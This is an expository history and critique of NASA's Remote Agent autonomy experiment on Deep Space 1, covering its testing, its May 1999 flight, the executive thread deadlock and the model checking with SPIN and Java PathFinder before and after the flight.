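These figures are only a rough guide to the number of bugs. Some reports were change requests or reminders to check something, and developers fixed many bugs without filing a report. Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of testing on the Babybeds and the Radbed.

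Bernard and colleagues divide the reports into errors in the domain models, errors in the engines (the general-purpose reasoning software) and other problems, such as the format of files exchanged between components. About 45 per cent of the planner's reports concerned its model and fewer than 10 per cent its engine. Most of the executive's reports fell under "other" and arose from connecting it to the planner and Livingstone. The next largest group concerned models and tended to appear when the team moved to a more realistic testbed. Livingstone had the fewest reports of the three, and very few model or engine errors in the last four months. Its model consisted of many loosely connected parts that engineers could test separately.

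A low share of engine errors would support an important claim for model-based software, that a mission can reuse a proven engine and needs to validate only its own model. The share reported above is low, but Smith and colleagues list 57 engine bugs among 193 in the planner, nearly 30 per cent. The two counts cover different problems and may use different definitions of an engine error, so the engine's true share is uncertain.

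The choice of tests also affected the split. The team designed its formal tests to exercise the models, and tested the engines only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues defend this approach for code that has run unchanged for years with many different models, but concede that newer code deserved less confidence. After the flight, they concluded that the engines had also needed formal verification, especially the executive, which used concurrent threads.

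### When a correct search ran out of time

In early 1999, after formal testing of the planner had ended, engineers began to find new problems with it, which led to 22 change requests. In the vast majority of these, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan within the time limit. Its search was thrashing, repeatedly undoing and remaking choices without getting closer to a complete plan. This could easily happen after an unexpected fault, when the spacecraft would be in standby waiting for a new plan.

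One cause was a wrong assumption about how long turns would take. The longest turn in the planner tests took 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

In March 1999 the team replaced the six-day baseline scenario with a two-day one to meet the project's new limit on thrusting, which made planning harder. The longer scenario had gaps between activities, so the planner could usually fit in whatever else a goal required. Without those gaps the planner had to backtrack, and its method of always undoing the most recent choice first became a serious weakness. Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect. They write in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs, and in another that compressing the schedule caused new failures to find a plan.

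Another weakness was that the tests covered only pairs of values. One problem depended on three quantities together: the time the ion engine needed to start, the time until the next period for navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. If, to use invented figures, the pictures must begin in 90 minutes, the engine takes 40 minutes to start and the turn takes 50, no time is left for thrusting. Any two of these figures are harmless if the third leaves more time, so a test set can contain every pair and still miss the combination. The team found the real problem by luck while integrating the software.

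None of these failures required an error in a planning rule, so a review of the domain model alone could have missed them all.

### Eighty-eight tests for 172,800 possible times

With the flight so close, the team could not rebuild the whole test set around the two-day scenario. It focused on the variation it considered most crucial, the time at which a fault might force the executive to request a new plan. That could be any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days.

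The team first designed the scenario so that no known harmful combination would occur, no matter when a new plan became necessary. It then had to check that the design worked without testing every second of the scenario.

Plans with slightly different start times usually have the same structure, and the method relied on this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the spacecraft must begin taking pictures at 14:00 and needs 20 minutes to turn to the asteroid. A plan that starts at 12:00 and one that starts at 12:10 can contain the same activities in the same order. If the plan starts after 13:40, the turn no longer fits and the planner must produce a different kind of plan, so 13:40 is a boundary time.

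Engineers who knew the planner's model worked out 25 such boundaries by hand. They wrote 88 tests for plans starting at, near or between these boundaries, about one test for every 2,000 possible start times. The tests revealed two new bugs. From the results, the team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

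The explicit model helped here because engineers could use its rules to work out where the planner's behaviour would change. The 0.5 per cent figure depends on the quality of their analysis, since a missed boundary could have hidden more failures, and it applies to only one scenario and one kind of variation. Smith and colleagues state that when they delivered the planner, they had no objective measure of its reliability.

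They also estimated how much testing the planner would need to handle every kind of goal, as a later mission would require. Describing the full range of goals would take 140 parameters. Covering every pair of parameter values would take 175 tests if each parameter had three values, or 337 if each had five, which is close to the number the team had already run. It would be harder to generate hundreds of sets of goals automatically and remove those that no planner could achieve. Testing only pairs could still miss problems that involve three or more parameters.

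### Leaving known bugs in place

Throughout 1998 the team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, every proposed fix had to go before a board of senior members of the experiment team, who examined the specific lines of code and voted. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project also set up its own board.

The experiment's board rejected 18 of 66 change requests. It became stricter as the flight approached, rejecting 8 of the last 20 and 6 of the last 10. Each fix changed software that had already been through several rounds of tests, and the team no longer had time to repeat them all on the slow testbeds. The board often had to choose between tested software with a known bug and corrected software with little evidence that it worked as a whole. If the team could avoid the bug by restricting the scenario or the inputs, the board tended to leave the code alone.

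The team handled some necessary changes to the models in the same way, by giving operators a rule against creating the situation in question.

In March 1999 the project became concerned about thermal effects and decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use. The team met this late request by changing the scenario. They kept the simulated stuck camera switch active for the full two days, so Remote Agent could never switch the camera off.

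Bernard and colleagues say that the domain models supported local changes, but that late changes were impossible to include because of the tests each one required.

### Safeguards that any software could have had

Either ground controllers or fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. This was the most basic of several measures that reassured the project and did not depend on goals or models. The team reasoned that, with this safeguard, Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using too many resources or issuing improper commands.

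To test what would happen if Remote Agent used too many resources, engineers had it run a script that deliberately consumed memory, processor time and transmission capacity. To guard against improper commands, the specialists responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed records of the commands issued in the normal scenarios, and software checked the commands against the flight rules. This resembled the review of an ordinary command sequence, except that a new plan made after an unexpected fault might contain commands in an order that no specialist had seen.

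The team also held two rehearsals with the operations staff. The Hotbench ran Remote Agent and sent its data to workstations in the mission control centre. One rehearsal covered the first hours of the 12-hour scenario, mainly to practise starting the software, and the other covered the whole two-day scenario.

Operators also needed to know roughly when things would happen, so that the right specialists could be at their stations. The team gave them a predicted events file, which listed the commands Remote Agent was likely to issue and the higher-level actions those commands were part of. Engineers produce similar predictions for ordinary sequences, but here the list of actions came from the plan.

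### What goals, plans and models added

The gradual increase in autonomy made more use of Remote Agent's design, which allowed six levels, from direct commands to goals alone. The team intended to begin at the third level, where the executive runs a plan made on the ground, and then move to the sixth. The 12-hour scenario was meant to build confidence at the third level. It involved neither onboard planning nor the ion engine, and operators would have had a complete plan before the spacecraft began to carry it out.

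According to Pell and colleagues, ground operators had asked to use ordinary sequences in some situations and the onboard planner in others, or both at once. They also wanted to decide when the spacecraft should make a new plan and when it should wait for help, and to be able to force it into a stable state they could analyse.

An ordinary executive could have provided the lowest levels of autonomy, but the intermediate levels depended on how Remote Agent represented goals and plans. It represented both as tokens on timelines, so operators could specify particular activities in as much detail as they liked. The planner treated those activities as additional goals, checked them against its model and added whatever else they required.

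According to Bernard and colleagues, the spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with the executive or Livingstone. The builders therefore ran an identical planner on the ground to predict how the onboard one would perform. The ground planner received data from the spacecraft and used the Papabed's copies of the navigation and attitude control software. Its predictions were reliable only if it had the same inputs as the onboard planner, and during the flight the spacecraft and the Papabed turned out to have different lists of asteroids.

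Another tool plotted the depth of the planner's search against the number of steps taken. A search that never backtracked produced a straight diagonal line. If the depth stayed about the same while the number of steps kept rising, the planner was backtracking, and if this went on for long, it was unlikely to finish in time. Engineers could also compare the plot from the spacecraft with one from the ground planner. The plot gave early warning of the kind of failure that had troubled the team in 1999, but did not show whether the finished plan was good.

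Two other displays drew directly on the plan and the hardware model. One showed activities on timelines, with colours for those under way, complete or overdue. The other was a diagram of the spacecraft's components, coloured to show the condition that a second copy of Livingstone, on the ground, inferred for each. Engineers had built the timeline display for debugging, and it could not handle missing data, so it showed some activities incorrectly during the flight.

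Bernard and colleagues say the ground planner was especially useful for building confidence among mission staff unfamiliar with such software. This is the builders' own judgement, and they did not measure how much any one tool contributed. An autonomous program without readable goals would have needed the disabling command and the review of commands just as much, and both would have been nearly as easy to provide.

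### Changing models and writing goals

Bernard and colleagues list model validation among their biggest challenges. Even a small change to a model required laborious analysis and testing. The readable rules helped greatly in checking that a change was correct in itself. The difficulty came from unexpected interactions, for instance when engineers had written two parts of a model under different unstated assumptions.

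They also report that the models needed little tuning. During the first year and a half, the planner's model changed only to make the search more efficient, not because the team had learned something new about the spacecraft. This is good evidence that engineers can write abstract models early in a project. But changes made for the search still caused problems. Smith and colleagues record that the team repeatedly added parameters to goals and other tokens, mostly to carry values that new rules or heuristics needed, and that changing a token's definition could invalidate existing test files.

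The way the builders had divided the work added to the burden. One group specialised in the planner, another in the executive and a third in Livingstone, and each modelled the whole spacecraft for its own engine. Anyone who wanted to understand how Remote Agent would command the camera had to talk to three people. The team recommended that later projects assign each part of the spacecraft to a single group and have spacecraft specialists write the models themselves.

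Writing the goals was harder than the two short sentences for the flight suggest. In the mission profile, the goal for orbit determination needed values for its frequency, its duration and how far the planner could move it. Other entries specified when each planning period ended and how much power would be available. For the two-day scenario, the author also had to choose goals and times that would not make the planner's search thrash.

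Bernard and colleagues called this work a "black art" that only one or two people on their team could perform. They concluded that mission planners and operators would have to be able to write goals themselves, and that this would require graphical timelines and automatic checks for contradictions. The team was still building such a tool when it published its report.

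## Remote Agent in flight, May 1999

The Deep Space 1 project set aside three weeks for Remote Agent, starting on 10 May 1999, which left time to repeat the experiment if something went wrong. A problem on the spacecraft four days before the start cut the three weeks to one.

### A week lost before the start

*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the public diary of the mission's chief engineer, gives the fullest account of the problem. At the beginning of May, operators sent up a change to the main flight software so that it could work with Remote Agent, and the changed software was running by 4 May. On 6 May they began sending Remote Agent's files. During the transfer that evening, the spacecraft detected a problem and fault protection put it into a safe configuration. A transmission from the Deep Space Network had broken off just beforehand. Such interruptions happened occasionally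 and had never been linked to a spacecraft fault, but engineers were investigating a possible connection. On 15 May they still did not know the cause.

The spacecraft was back in its normal configuration by the next afternoon. But entering the safe configuration had deleted the software change, so operators had to send and install it again, which took until 11 May. Bernard and colleagues estimate that the full recovery took about a week. The recovery also used time meant for preparing for the July asteroid encounter, so the project took back the third week of the experiment, leaving only the week of 17 May.

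The project agreed to skip the 12-hour confidence test and go straight to the two-day scenario. Bernard and colleagues call this strong evidence that the project already had significant confidence in Remote Agent. It is some evidence, since the project could have insisted on the gentler test or cancelled the experiment. But the project had other reasons to agree, because the two-day scenario mattered more, time was short, and operators could end either test with a single command. Skipping the first test also removed the gradual start the team had intended, so Remote Agent would begin by making its own plan.

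### The first plan

On Monday 17 May, operators sent the command that gave Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1. The spacecraft was about 120 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back. At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that the two-day scenario had started, and the planner soon began its first plan.

The team followed the planner's search on a plot of depth against steps and compared it with the plot from a rehearsal on the Papabed the day before. As far as anyone knew, the conditions were the same, but the line from the spacecraft bent away from the diagonal, which meant the planner was backtracking much more than it had in the rehearsal. Unlike some searches on the ground earlier that year, this one finished, and the plan was valid.

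The team later traced the difference to the navigation file that held the asteroid goals. The spacecraft's copy did not match the one on the Papabed, so AutoNav gave the planner different requests for pictures, and the planner had to solve a problem that nobody had tried on the ground. Bernard and colleagues do not say how the asteroid lists differed, but different asteroids generally require different turns, so a plan that fits one list may not fit another.

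### Robustness or unpredictability

Bernard and colleagues concluded from the episode that the planner was robust to last-minute changes in its goals. Rayman drew the same conclusion in his log for 19 May.

The mismatch also made people uneasy, and Bernard and colleagues were surprised that this unease mirrored the objections of critics of autonomy. By the team's account, these critics, whom it neither names nor quotes, expect an autonomous system to be completely predictable. The team replied that the combination of pictures was new, but that it had already tested how the planner achieved each picture. It argued that confidence in complex behaviour can be built from confidence in the parts.

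This answer is convincing about the plan's legality. The planner does not finish until the plan satisfies every rule in the model, so a new combination of familiar pictures should still produce a legal plan. The answer is much less convincing about whether the planner will finish in time, because that depends on how the goals interact. Testing each picture separately would not reveal a harmful combination like the one the team had found by luck before the flight.

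One success with an accidental change is also weak evidence of robustness, because it does not show how different the file could have been before the planner failed. The critics have better evidence on predictability, because the team had rehearsed the same scenario with the same planner the day before and still did not foresee how the search would go.

The surprise came from the planner's input. With the right file, the Papabed's planner would presumably have searched much as the flight planner did. Comparing the two files before the start would have exposed the mismatch, but reviewing the domain model would not have, because the model did not list the asteroids.

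### The stuck camera and the second plan

The simulated camera fault came next. After several failed attempts to switch the camera off, Remote Agent abandoned its plan and made a new one that left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it would use. Rayman reported on Monday evening that Remote Agent was already carrying out the new plan.

The team had designed the fault to demonstrate diagnosis, attempted repair and replanning, and the whole sequence ran on the flight computer without help from the ground. The demonstration did not test the camera's hardware, because Remote Agent's commands to the camera switch were not issued, according to Bernard and colleagues' description of the models.

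Under the second plan, the spacecraft turned to each of its target asteroids and took all the pictures while out of contact with the ground. It then turned to its thrusting direction, prepared the ion engine and switched it on. By Rayman's account, the experiment had now met at least 70 per cent of its objectives.

### The engine that stayed on

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ended the thrusting when it should have.

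Remote Agent sent a short message to the ground for each significant event. The messages covered the progress of the plan and all communication between its components and with the flight software. From these the team could quickly rule out several explanations:

- The program had not crashed, because other parts of it were still working.
- The executive had not aborted the plan, which would have led to standby and a request for a new one.
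- The executive had not simply failed to send the command to stop the engine, because it had stopped carrying out the plan altogether.

SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reprints JPL's status report, also says that the component issuing commands had suspended operation while others continued.

The spacecraft was healthy, so operators did not need to end the experiment immediately. Rayman explains that they avoided anything that might destroy evidence, since the purpose of the mission was to test new technology. The executive could still accept individual low-level commands, and the team sent several to learn more about its state. Some responses gave clues to the cause. At 4:10 p.m., with the diagnostic data on the ground, operators sent the command to halt the experiment. A back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine shut the engine down.

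By late afternoon the team had identified the cause, a deadlock between two of the executive's threads. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a JPL press release from June, claims that Remote Agent provided all the clues, and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying that it supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. Neither Bernard and colleagues nor Rayman mentions such a list. In their accounts, engineers worked out the cause from telemetry and from the responses to their own commands. The detailed record of events clearly helped them, but Livingstone modeled the spacecraft's hardware, not the executive's threads.

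According to the press release, Remote Agent operated for 29 hours in this first run. But for the last nine of those hours the team knew that the executive had stopped, so Remote Agent carried out its plans for at most 20 of the intended 48 hours.

### New goals but no patch

The remaining 30 per cent of the objectives needed another run. Rayman had already mentioned in his log for Monday a brief further experiment later in the week, so the project had at least considered another run.

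In about 10 hours overnight, the team designed a six-hour scenario, implemented it and tested it on the Papabed. The scenario included ion thrusting, three simulated faults and back-to-back planning, in which the planner prepares the next plan while the executive carries out the current one. The team also wrote a patch for the deadlock and tested it with the new scenario. On Wednesday the team proposed the new experiment to the project, which accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough to build confidence in it.

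The scenario and the patch were both only a night old, but the scenario gave new inputs to software that had been through months of tests, and the planner would check those inputs against the same rules as before. The patch would have changed the code that coordinated the executive's threads. Errors in that code may depend on exact timing, so one night of successful tests would have been weak evidence that the patch was safe. The experiment's change board had followed similar reasoning before the flight.

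Nayak and colleagues find the refusal unsurprising, but they think it remarkable that the project agreed to run a scenario within days of its conception. They see this as further evidence of trust in Remote Agent. The risk was also small, because the run was short and the same safeguards applied.

The quick redesign is the clearest practical benefit of explicit goals in this flight. The engineers could state new goals and choose new faults, and leave the planner to work out the detailed activities and their times. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development, said in the June press release that without onboard planning, the ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. This is a developer's estimate, and no conventional team worked on the same problem for comparison. The redesign was also quick because the few specialists who could write the goals were available.

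The project had to accept the risk that the deadlock would happen again. The team considered this very unlikely because the program had run about 3,000 times on the ground without deadlocking. But it had deadlocked on its first run in flight. That would have been extremely unlikely if deadlocks were as rare in flight as on the ground, so the ground record was probably a poor guide to the risk. A contingency procedure, which the team had tested in advance but did not need, was a better safeguard. It would have let the team meet most of its objectives even if the executive had deadlocked again.

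### A lost message about the engine

The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday 21 May, according to NASA's website for the experiment, and ended at about 1:30 p.m. In his log for 23 May, Rayman describes how Remote Agent handled the three simulated faults:

- An electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it.
- A sensor gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly blamed the sensor instead of the device it was measuring.
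- A thruster appeared to be stuck closed, and Remote Agent switched to a method of attitude control that did not need it.

The first two faults make a useful pair, because Remote Agent had to tell a broken device from a broken sensor.

A fourth problem, this one real, arose when it was time to start the ion engine. One of the preparatory commands took effect, but the message confirming this never reached Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues say it was lost somewhere between the flight software and the Remote Agent Experiment Manager, the program that relayed messages between that software and Remote Agent. This left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. Without the confirmation, the executive stopped the start-up sequence, sent the engine no further commands and continued with the rest of the plan.

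The team had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the flight software had repeated the sensor values at regular intervals, the next message would have corrected the estimate, but the team had decided that this was outside the scope of the experiment.

Telemetry again helped narrow down the problem. The team could tell immediately that a message had either not been sent or not been received, but could not tell which. The problem was still under investigation on 28 May, and Bernard and colleagues later reported that the cause had not been found.

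The error did not harm the spacecraft, and its only reported effect was that the planned thrusting did not take place. This was partly because the lost message was a confirmation, and without it the executive did less. A wrong estimate at another point, such as one that showed a running engine as already off, could have been more serious. The planner's rules and Livingstone's model could both be correct and still not protect against such an error, because their conclusions depended on the messages they received.

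### What "100 per cent" covered

After the second run, the team and JPL announced that Remote Agent had met 100 per cent of its objectives. The Deep Space 1 project required formal objectives for each of its 12 technologies. Most of Remote Agent's objectives were to demonstrate capabilities, so a run could meet them without completing its scenario. Rayman explains, for instance, that the missing thrust on Friday did not affect the result because Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week.

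Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives for the three main components. Most of them correspond to an event in the published accounts of the flight:

| Component | Objective | Event in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Make plans on board | First plan, 17 May |
| Planner | Reject low-priority goals that cannot be achieved | None described |
| Planner | Make a new plan after a failure | Stuck camera, 17 May |
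| Planner | Make back-to-back plans | Part of the 21 May scenario |
| Planner | Accept changes to goals from the ground | None described during a run |
| Executive | Accept low-level commands | Diagnosis, 18 May |
| Executive | Start onboard planning | First plan, 17 May |
| Executive | Carry out plans made on board and on the ground | Onboard plans only |
| Executive | Recognise and respond to a failed plan | Stuck camera, 17 May |
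| Executive | Maintain required conditions despite failures | Simulated faults, 21 May |
| Livingstone | Confirm that commands have taken effect | Both runs |
| Livingstone | Detect, identify and recover from failures | Simulated faults, 21 May |
| Livingstone | Accept corrections to its state estimate from the ground | None described |

Despite the gaps, the team may have met those objectives, since parts of the scenarios may have gone unreported. But the skipped 12-hour test was the one designed to run a plan made on the ground and to show the planner rejecting goals. The accounts do not explain how the team covered these later or how it calculated the figures of 70 and 100 per cent.

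None of the 13 objectives sets a minimum length of operation or a failure rate. Bernard and colleagues describe the first aim as showing that Remote Agent could command a spacecraft "for an extended period of time", but they translated this into a list of capabilities. Another aim was to adapt models and scenarios to the flight team's constraints, even late in development. The team adapted the scenarios but acknowledged that it did not adapt the models when changes came late.

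The flight tested Remote Agent only on the subsystems that the team had modelled. This was narrower than the question JPL had asked in a press release on the day the experiment began, which was whether a spacecraft could function "entirely on its own" so far from Earth. On the modelled subsystems, Remote Agent planned from goals, carried out much of what it had planned and responded correctly to four simulated hardware faults. Two unplanned faults also occurred, a deadlock in the executive and a lost message, and Remote Agent's hardware models covered neither.

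## The deadlock and the model checking before and after it

The executive stopped carrying out its plan because two of its threads were each waiting for a signal only the other could send. Bernard and colleagues trace the deadlock to a missing critical section in the plan-execution code. A critical section is a stretch of program that one thread completes before any other can interfere. Two years before the flight, researchers at Ames had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, prints the code for both errors.

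### How a thread can miss a signal

In the 1997 example, the executive kept a table of the properties its tasks had locked, such as "the camera is on", and a database of the properties that currently held on the spacecraft. A monitoring process, which Havelund and colleagues call the daemon, compared the two and interrupted the affected tasks if a locked property no longer held.

The daemon slept until there was something to check. Whenever a thread changed the database or the lock table, it signalled an event, which woke any thread waiting for that event. The executive did not store signals, so a thread that went to sleep just after the signal was sent missed it.

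The programmers had allowed for changes that happened while the daemon was busy. Each event had a counter that went up by one with every signal, and the daemon remembered the total of the two counters from the last time it had noted a change. It repeated these steps:

1. Compare the lock table with the database, and start a recovery if a locked property no longer holds.
2. Add up the two counters and compare the result with the remembered total.
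3. If the total has changed, remember the new one and go back to step 1.
4. If it has not changed, go to sleep until the next signal, then go back to step 1.

The flaw is that another thread can run after the comparison in step 2 but before the daemon falls asleep in step 4. The table shows how this happens, with invented counter values:

| Step | What happens | Database counter | Lock counter | Remembered total |
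|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon finds that all locked properties hold | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | The daemon adds the counters, gets 5 and decides to sleep | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | Another thread records that the camera has gone off and signals the change, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | The daemon goes to sleep | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The counters now add up to 6, so a second comparison would reveal the change. But the daemon has already made its comparison and is waiting for another signal. The camera is off, and the tasks that need it continue as if it were on. The next signal of either kind would wake the daemon, which would then find the fault, but possibly too late to save the pictures.

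The error in this example is in the process that should enforce the goal. The goal is correct, and the lock that represents it is still in the table.

Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the start of the wait into one critical section, so that no other thread could run between them. Step 3 could then happen only before the comparison or after the daemon had fallen asleep, and the daemon would find out about the camera in both cases. In the first, it would get a total of 6 and check the table again. In the second, the signal would wake it.

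### The same gap in the flight code

The code that failed in flight was in a different module, the part of the executive that ran plans. Havelund and colleagues changed the names in the published code for confidentiality, so exactly what the two threads did is unclear. The published loop makes the same kind of comparison as the daemon, and another thread can again run between the comparison and the wait.

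But the consequences were worse, because these two threads depended on each other, whereas the daemon could receive signals from many sources. The first thread waited for event A and then signalled event B. The second waited for B and then signalled A. The next table again uses invented values. It also assumes that the second thread had the same form as the first, because the published code includes only one of them.

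| Step | What happens | Counter A | First thread remembers | Counter B | Second thread remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first thread signals B, which wakes the second | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | The first thread sees that counter A is still 4 and decides to wait for A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | The second thread notes the new value of B and signals A, but the first is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
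| 4 | The second thread sees that counter B is still 5 and goes to sleep, waiting for B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | The first thread goes to sleep, waiting for A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Only the second thread can signal A, and only the first can signal B, so both sleep indefinitely. A critical section around each thread's comparison and wait would prevent the deadlock.

The goals and the plan were sound. The plan called for the engine to stop, but the process that should have stopped it was no longer running the plan. Reviewing the goals, the domain model or the finished plan could not have exposed the error, because none of them covers the order in which the executive's threads run.

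### Why 300 hours of testing missed it

Havelund and colleagues report that the error did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Engineers could choose the goals, the faults and the simulated spacecraft's responses, but they could not control exactly when the executive switched threads. Havelund and colleagues note that this timing is highly sensitive to the operating system and the other tasks running.

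Repeating a test does not necessarily vary the timing much. In the flight code, the second thread replied soon after the first had signalled. If the reply came before the comparison, the first thread saw that the counter had changed. If it came after the first thread had fallen asleep, the signal woke it. The reply was lost only if it came after the comparison but before the thread fell asleep. On the same testbed, the second thread may well have replied at a safe moment nearly every time, and a slightly different load on the flight computer could have shifted the reply into that gap. Nobody has published timings that would confirm this, but it would explain why the program ran so many times on the ground without deadlocking and then deadlocked on its first run in flight.

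Classifying Remote Agent as flight software might have helped the project find the deadlock before the flight. Havelund and colleagues note that, as an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Its formal qualification relied on conventional tests, and the model checking done before the flight was only a feasibility study.

### The 1997 study with SPIN

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a finite model to test whether a stated property holds. It suits errors of this kind because it does not depend on the timing of any particular run. The model checker SPIN, designed by Gerard Holzmann, tries every order in which a model's threads could take their steps. If some order violates the property, SPIN prints the steps that lead to the violation, in a form much like the rows of the tables above.

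The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. But many of these lead to the same state, and SPIN needs to explore each state only once. If a state recorded only how far each thread had got, there would be 121 states, 11 positions for one thread times 11 for the other. The values of variables add many more, so a model has to be much simpler than the program it represents.

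In April and May 1997, the Ames researchers applied SPIN to the executive's core services, which managed its concurrent tasks and their property locks. They rewrote this part of the executive, about 3,000 lines of Lisp, by hand as a 500-line model in PROMELA, SPIN's language. They kept the important operations on the lock table, left out most of the rest, and limited the number of tasks and properties. *Java Model Checking*, a set of slides by Visser, Havelund and colleagues from the same group, calls this the "meat-axe" treatment.

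Once they had a model, they tested two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- **Abort:** if a locked property stops holding, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

They checked the release property with a test at the end of each task. The abort property concerns something that must happen eventually, so they wrote it as a formula in temporal logic:

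□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", and ◇ means "now or at some later point". The formula requires that whenever a property breaks, the tasks that depend on it are eventually notified. An ordinary test cannot easily check this, because a task that has not been notified when the test ends might still be notified later. SPIN can search the model for a run in which the tasks are never notified.

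The study found five errors. Three violated the abort property, including the daemon's missed signal. One violated the release property: the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not the release. The fifth error made the program run some code twice, which wasted time but did no serious harm.

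Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the verification took about one more week. Nearly all the effort went into understanding and translating the Lisp code. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in 0.5 to 20 seconds and with 2 to 7 megabytes of memory.

Havelund and colleagues reported that Remote Agent's programmers said the study had found errors they would probably have missed otherwise, and that it had identified a major design flaw. The flight shows the study's value more clearly than this praise does, because an error of the same form escaped months of testing and stopped the executive.

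In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues argue that several of the errors were programming mistakes, such as forgetting a critical section, not design flaws. Design documents usually omit such details, so checking the design alone would not have found these errors. They therefore argue that researchers should apply model checking to programs as well.

### Why the first discovery did not prevent the second error

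Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their 1997 work did not protect the flight. The work was meant to evaluate the verification tools, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. Also, programmers wrote the faulty plan-execution code after the study ended.

The second reason matters more. Even a complete check of the executive in spring 1997 could not have found an error in code that did not exist yet. Someone would have had to repeat the analysis as the program changed, and with a hand-made model that would have taken a lot of work. The analysis of this one part of the executive took 13 person-weeks, about a quarter of the effort that went into Remote Agent's formal testing.

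But there were easier ways to use the result. The 1997 study had identified a recognisable pattern, in which a thread compares a counter and then waits, with no protection between the two steps. Programmers could have searched later code for that pattern, or put the comparison and the wait into a single protected operation and required everyone to use it. The published accounts do not mention either measure. Havelund and colleagues write only that the error was "reintroduced in a different subsystem".

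The exercise after the flight suggests that searching the code by eye might have worked, since people who remembered the 1997 error quickly recognised another of the same kind.

### The clean-room weekend

Shortly after the deadlock on Tuesday 18 May 1999, the researchers in Ames's Automated Software Engineering group heard that something had gone wrong and offered to help. On Friday morning, the Remote Agent team gave them access to the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it.

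That afternoon the group decided to run what it called a "clean room" experiment, in which it would have no contact with the people who had debugged the program. It wanted to finish before the Remote Agent team returned from mission control on Monday, both to avoid hints and to see whether it could have helped during a real emergency.

The researchers did know that the Remote Agent team had identified the error from data sent by the spacecraft. They had also heard that it involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. Bernard and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which both threads were within the executive. Either version would have led the researchers to look at code in which two processes wait for each other.

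They split into two teams:

1. On Friday afternoon, the front-end team began reading the code. It extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious, though it was not certain that they contained the error.
2. On Saturday afternoon, it gave these lines to the back-end team. It explained how the code was organised but not where it suspected a problem.
3. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code. It then wrote a much simpler version of the suspicious part in Java, a more widely used programming language.
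4. On Sunday morning, the back-end team ran this version through a tool called Java PathFinder, which reported a deadlock. It turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

Java PathFinder had grown out of the 1997 study. The group had spent 12 person-weeks on a model and wanted to automate the translation, so it built the program to convert a large subset of Java into PROMELA for SPIN to check. SPIN looked for deadlocks by default, so the back-end team did not have to know in advance which property had failed.

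The automatic translation did not help with the flight code, which was in Lisp. The back-end team still had to convert it to Java by hand, which Havelund and colleagues admit went against the tool's purpose. But producing the simplified version took only about two hours, because the team was now looking at a small piece of code and suspected a specific problem.

The model checker had help in finding the error. Members of both teams noticed that the code resembled the daemon from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say that this "contributed greatly" to narrowing the search. The model checker then showed that the suspected failure could happen and gave the exact steps that caused it. This was useful because an experienced reader can suspect a race condition in a lot of code that works correctly.

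### What the model checkers verified

In both exercises, the model checker examined a simplified, handwritten version of the code, not the code that flew. If SPIN reports an error, engineers can trace its steps through the original program to check whether it can occur there. All the errors found in the 1997 model were also in the Lisp code. If SPIN finds no errors, the original may still contain one that the simplification removed. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the 1997 model because they had not proved that their simplifications preserved errors.

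In the flight code, for example, the event counters could rise without limit, which would have given SPIN an infinite number of states. In the 1999 model, the team therefore made the counters run from 0 to 2 and then start again. A thread that misses exactly three signals then reads the same count as before and fails to detect them. This simplification could in principle produce a false error, and others could hide a real one.

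The group was also developing a tool to make such simplifications more reliable. For this program, it replaced the counters with true-or-false statements such as "the first thread's remembered value equals the event's counter". If that statement is true and the counter goes up by one, it becomes false. If the available information does not determine the new value, the simplified program allows both. The simplified program therefore keeps every behaviour of the more detailed version but may add others. The user still has to choose useful statements, because poor choices can make the result too rough to test the property. The tool worked on the Java model, so it could not correct mistakes in the translation from Lisp.

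Visser and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a second version of Java PathFinder, which ran compiled Java programs directly instead of translating them for SPIN. They converted the faulty code from Lisp to Java again, but the Java program had about 10⁶⁰ possible states, far too many to explore, so they used runtime analysis to decide where to search.

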